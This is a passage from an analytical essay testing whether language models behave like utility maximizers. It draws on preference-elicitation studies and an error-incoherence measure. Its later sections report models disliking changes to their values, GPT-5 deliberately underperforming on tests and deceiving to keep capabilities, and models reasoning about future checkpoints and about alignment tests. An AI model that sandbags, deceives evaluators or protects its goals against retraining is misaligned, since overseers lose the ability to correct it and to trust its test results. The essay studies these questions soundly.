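Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the description directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. Each prompt asked which state the model would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each one won. To these results they fitted a utility for each outcome that varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, so that

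P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ<sup>2</sup>(x) + σ<sup>2</sup>(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 1/2 each, the better one should win 84 percent of the time.

The fit improved with scale. Mazeika and colleagues measured scale by the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As scale increased, the fitted utilities more accurately predicted choices not used in the fitting, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Preferences also became less cyclic. A model that answered at random would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. When the researchers let the models answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest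 ones named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These results support the "as if" reading for the models they cover, and the claim is testable because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance. But the models don't match a utility maximizer perfectly. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1 percent cycle rate would mean about 200,000 cycles, while an exact utility maximizer has none. The models are also old, since the study appeared in February 2025.

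The question format limits what the answers reveal. A model that always replied "A" would choose each option half the time once the order was swapped, and the method would record it as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues include such effects deliberately, because people's choices also vary with framing, but averaging hides how much of an answer comes from the wording. The format also cannot record a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but someone who must choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will pick one whether or not she has a preference. Thornley's check, which adds a small bonus to one option and then to the other, would be more informative.

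One finding by Mazeika and colleagues shows that the form of a question can change a model's answer. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it does not prefer one country's people to another's. The researchers conclude that the comparisons uncover values that its direct answers leave out. The results could equally mean that the model has no single ranking and gives different answers to different questions. Deciding between these readings would require checking which answer matches what the model does when carrying out a task.

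They also offer evidence for the explanation. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates some quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes predicted the models' preferences, with greater accuracy in larger models. This shows that the activity carries information about the ranking, but the network may not use that information when it chooses. Another experiment is more suggestive. They trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios, as one would expect if many answers had a common source.

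The results on power are mixed for the forecast. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. The models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, with no clear trend by model size. These stated preferences come from systems that companies had trained to be agreeable assistants, so they are weak evidence of how such systems would use an opportunity to gain power.

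### Systematic and random errors

A utility maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail in this way or by taking "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

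Bias is the distance between the correct result and the model's average result, and variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose four AI agents have to set a dial to 50, and we run each of them many times.

| Agent's settings | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 and 61, equally often | 100 | 1 | 1% |
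| 40 and 60, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 60 every time | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 in nine runs out of ten, 150 in the tenth | 100 | 900 | 90% |

The first agent behaves as if it wanted the dial near 60, while the second seems to have no rival goal. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of scale varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence. The utility maximizer therefore describes these models less well on long tasks than on short ones, at least when they fail. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results, because a model may rank pairs of sentences consistently and still act incoherently over hundreds of steps.

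The last two rows show the measure's limits. An agent whose dial is stuck at 60 counts as perfectly coherent although it pursues nothing, like the robot that only twitches. The agent that usually obeys but sometimes turns the dial to 150 counts as 90 percent incoherent, even if it does so on purpose, perhaps when it thinks nobody is watching. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't rule out the kind of failure that worries people who expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own.

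The score is also a ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If bias<sup>2</sup> falls from 90 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, total error falls by 90 percent, but error-incoherence rises from 10 to 60 percent. Bias and variance matter separately for forecasting how dangerous future failures will be, and so does the size of the rare, large errors.

### Whether AI systems protect their goals

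The utility-maximizer model makes a more specific prediction about training. An agent that wants stamps expects fewer stamps if its designers retrain it to want coins. It judges the retraining by its current goal, so it should prevent the retraining if it can do so with little effort.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't irrational for failing to take the means to it. The argument works well for an agent that changes its mind, but it is less convincing when the agent learns in advance that its designers will retrain it, because stopping them is then a means to a goal it still has.

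Mazeika and colleagues looked for this pattern in stated preferences. They described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes would be reversed, and measured how much the model liked each future. Larger models disliked a reversal more when it would overturn a stronger preference. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

Other tests look at behaviour instead of stated preferences. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It behaved deceptively less often than the slightly older o3, and the goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced its deception. These results support the conditional forecast that a model with a clear goal may protect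 its means of achieving it, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has lasting goals of its own.

According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes change their current behavior based on how it will affect future checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved later in training. In some cases, they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

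If a system does this to preserve its present goals, it behaves as the utility-maximizer model predicts. But the model predicts that an agent will protect its goals whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the post describes the behaviour only as occasional. The prediction also applies to any goal the agent has, so a better test would be a case in which a system knows that its developers want to change a goal it already has.

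Even a system's written reasoning may not show why it acts as it does. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards in a model near the end of reinforcement learning, and found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an alignment evaluation. A model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. The same action could come from a goal the model is protecting or from a mistaken belief about what the graders want. A utility function can fit the choice either way, as with the walker and her umbrella, and only evidence about the system's beliefs could separate the two explanations.
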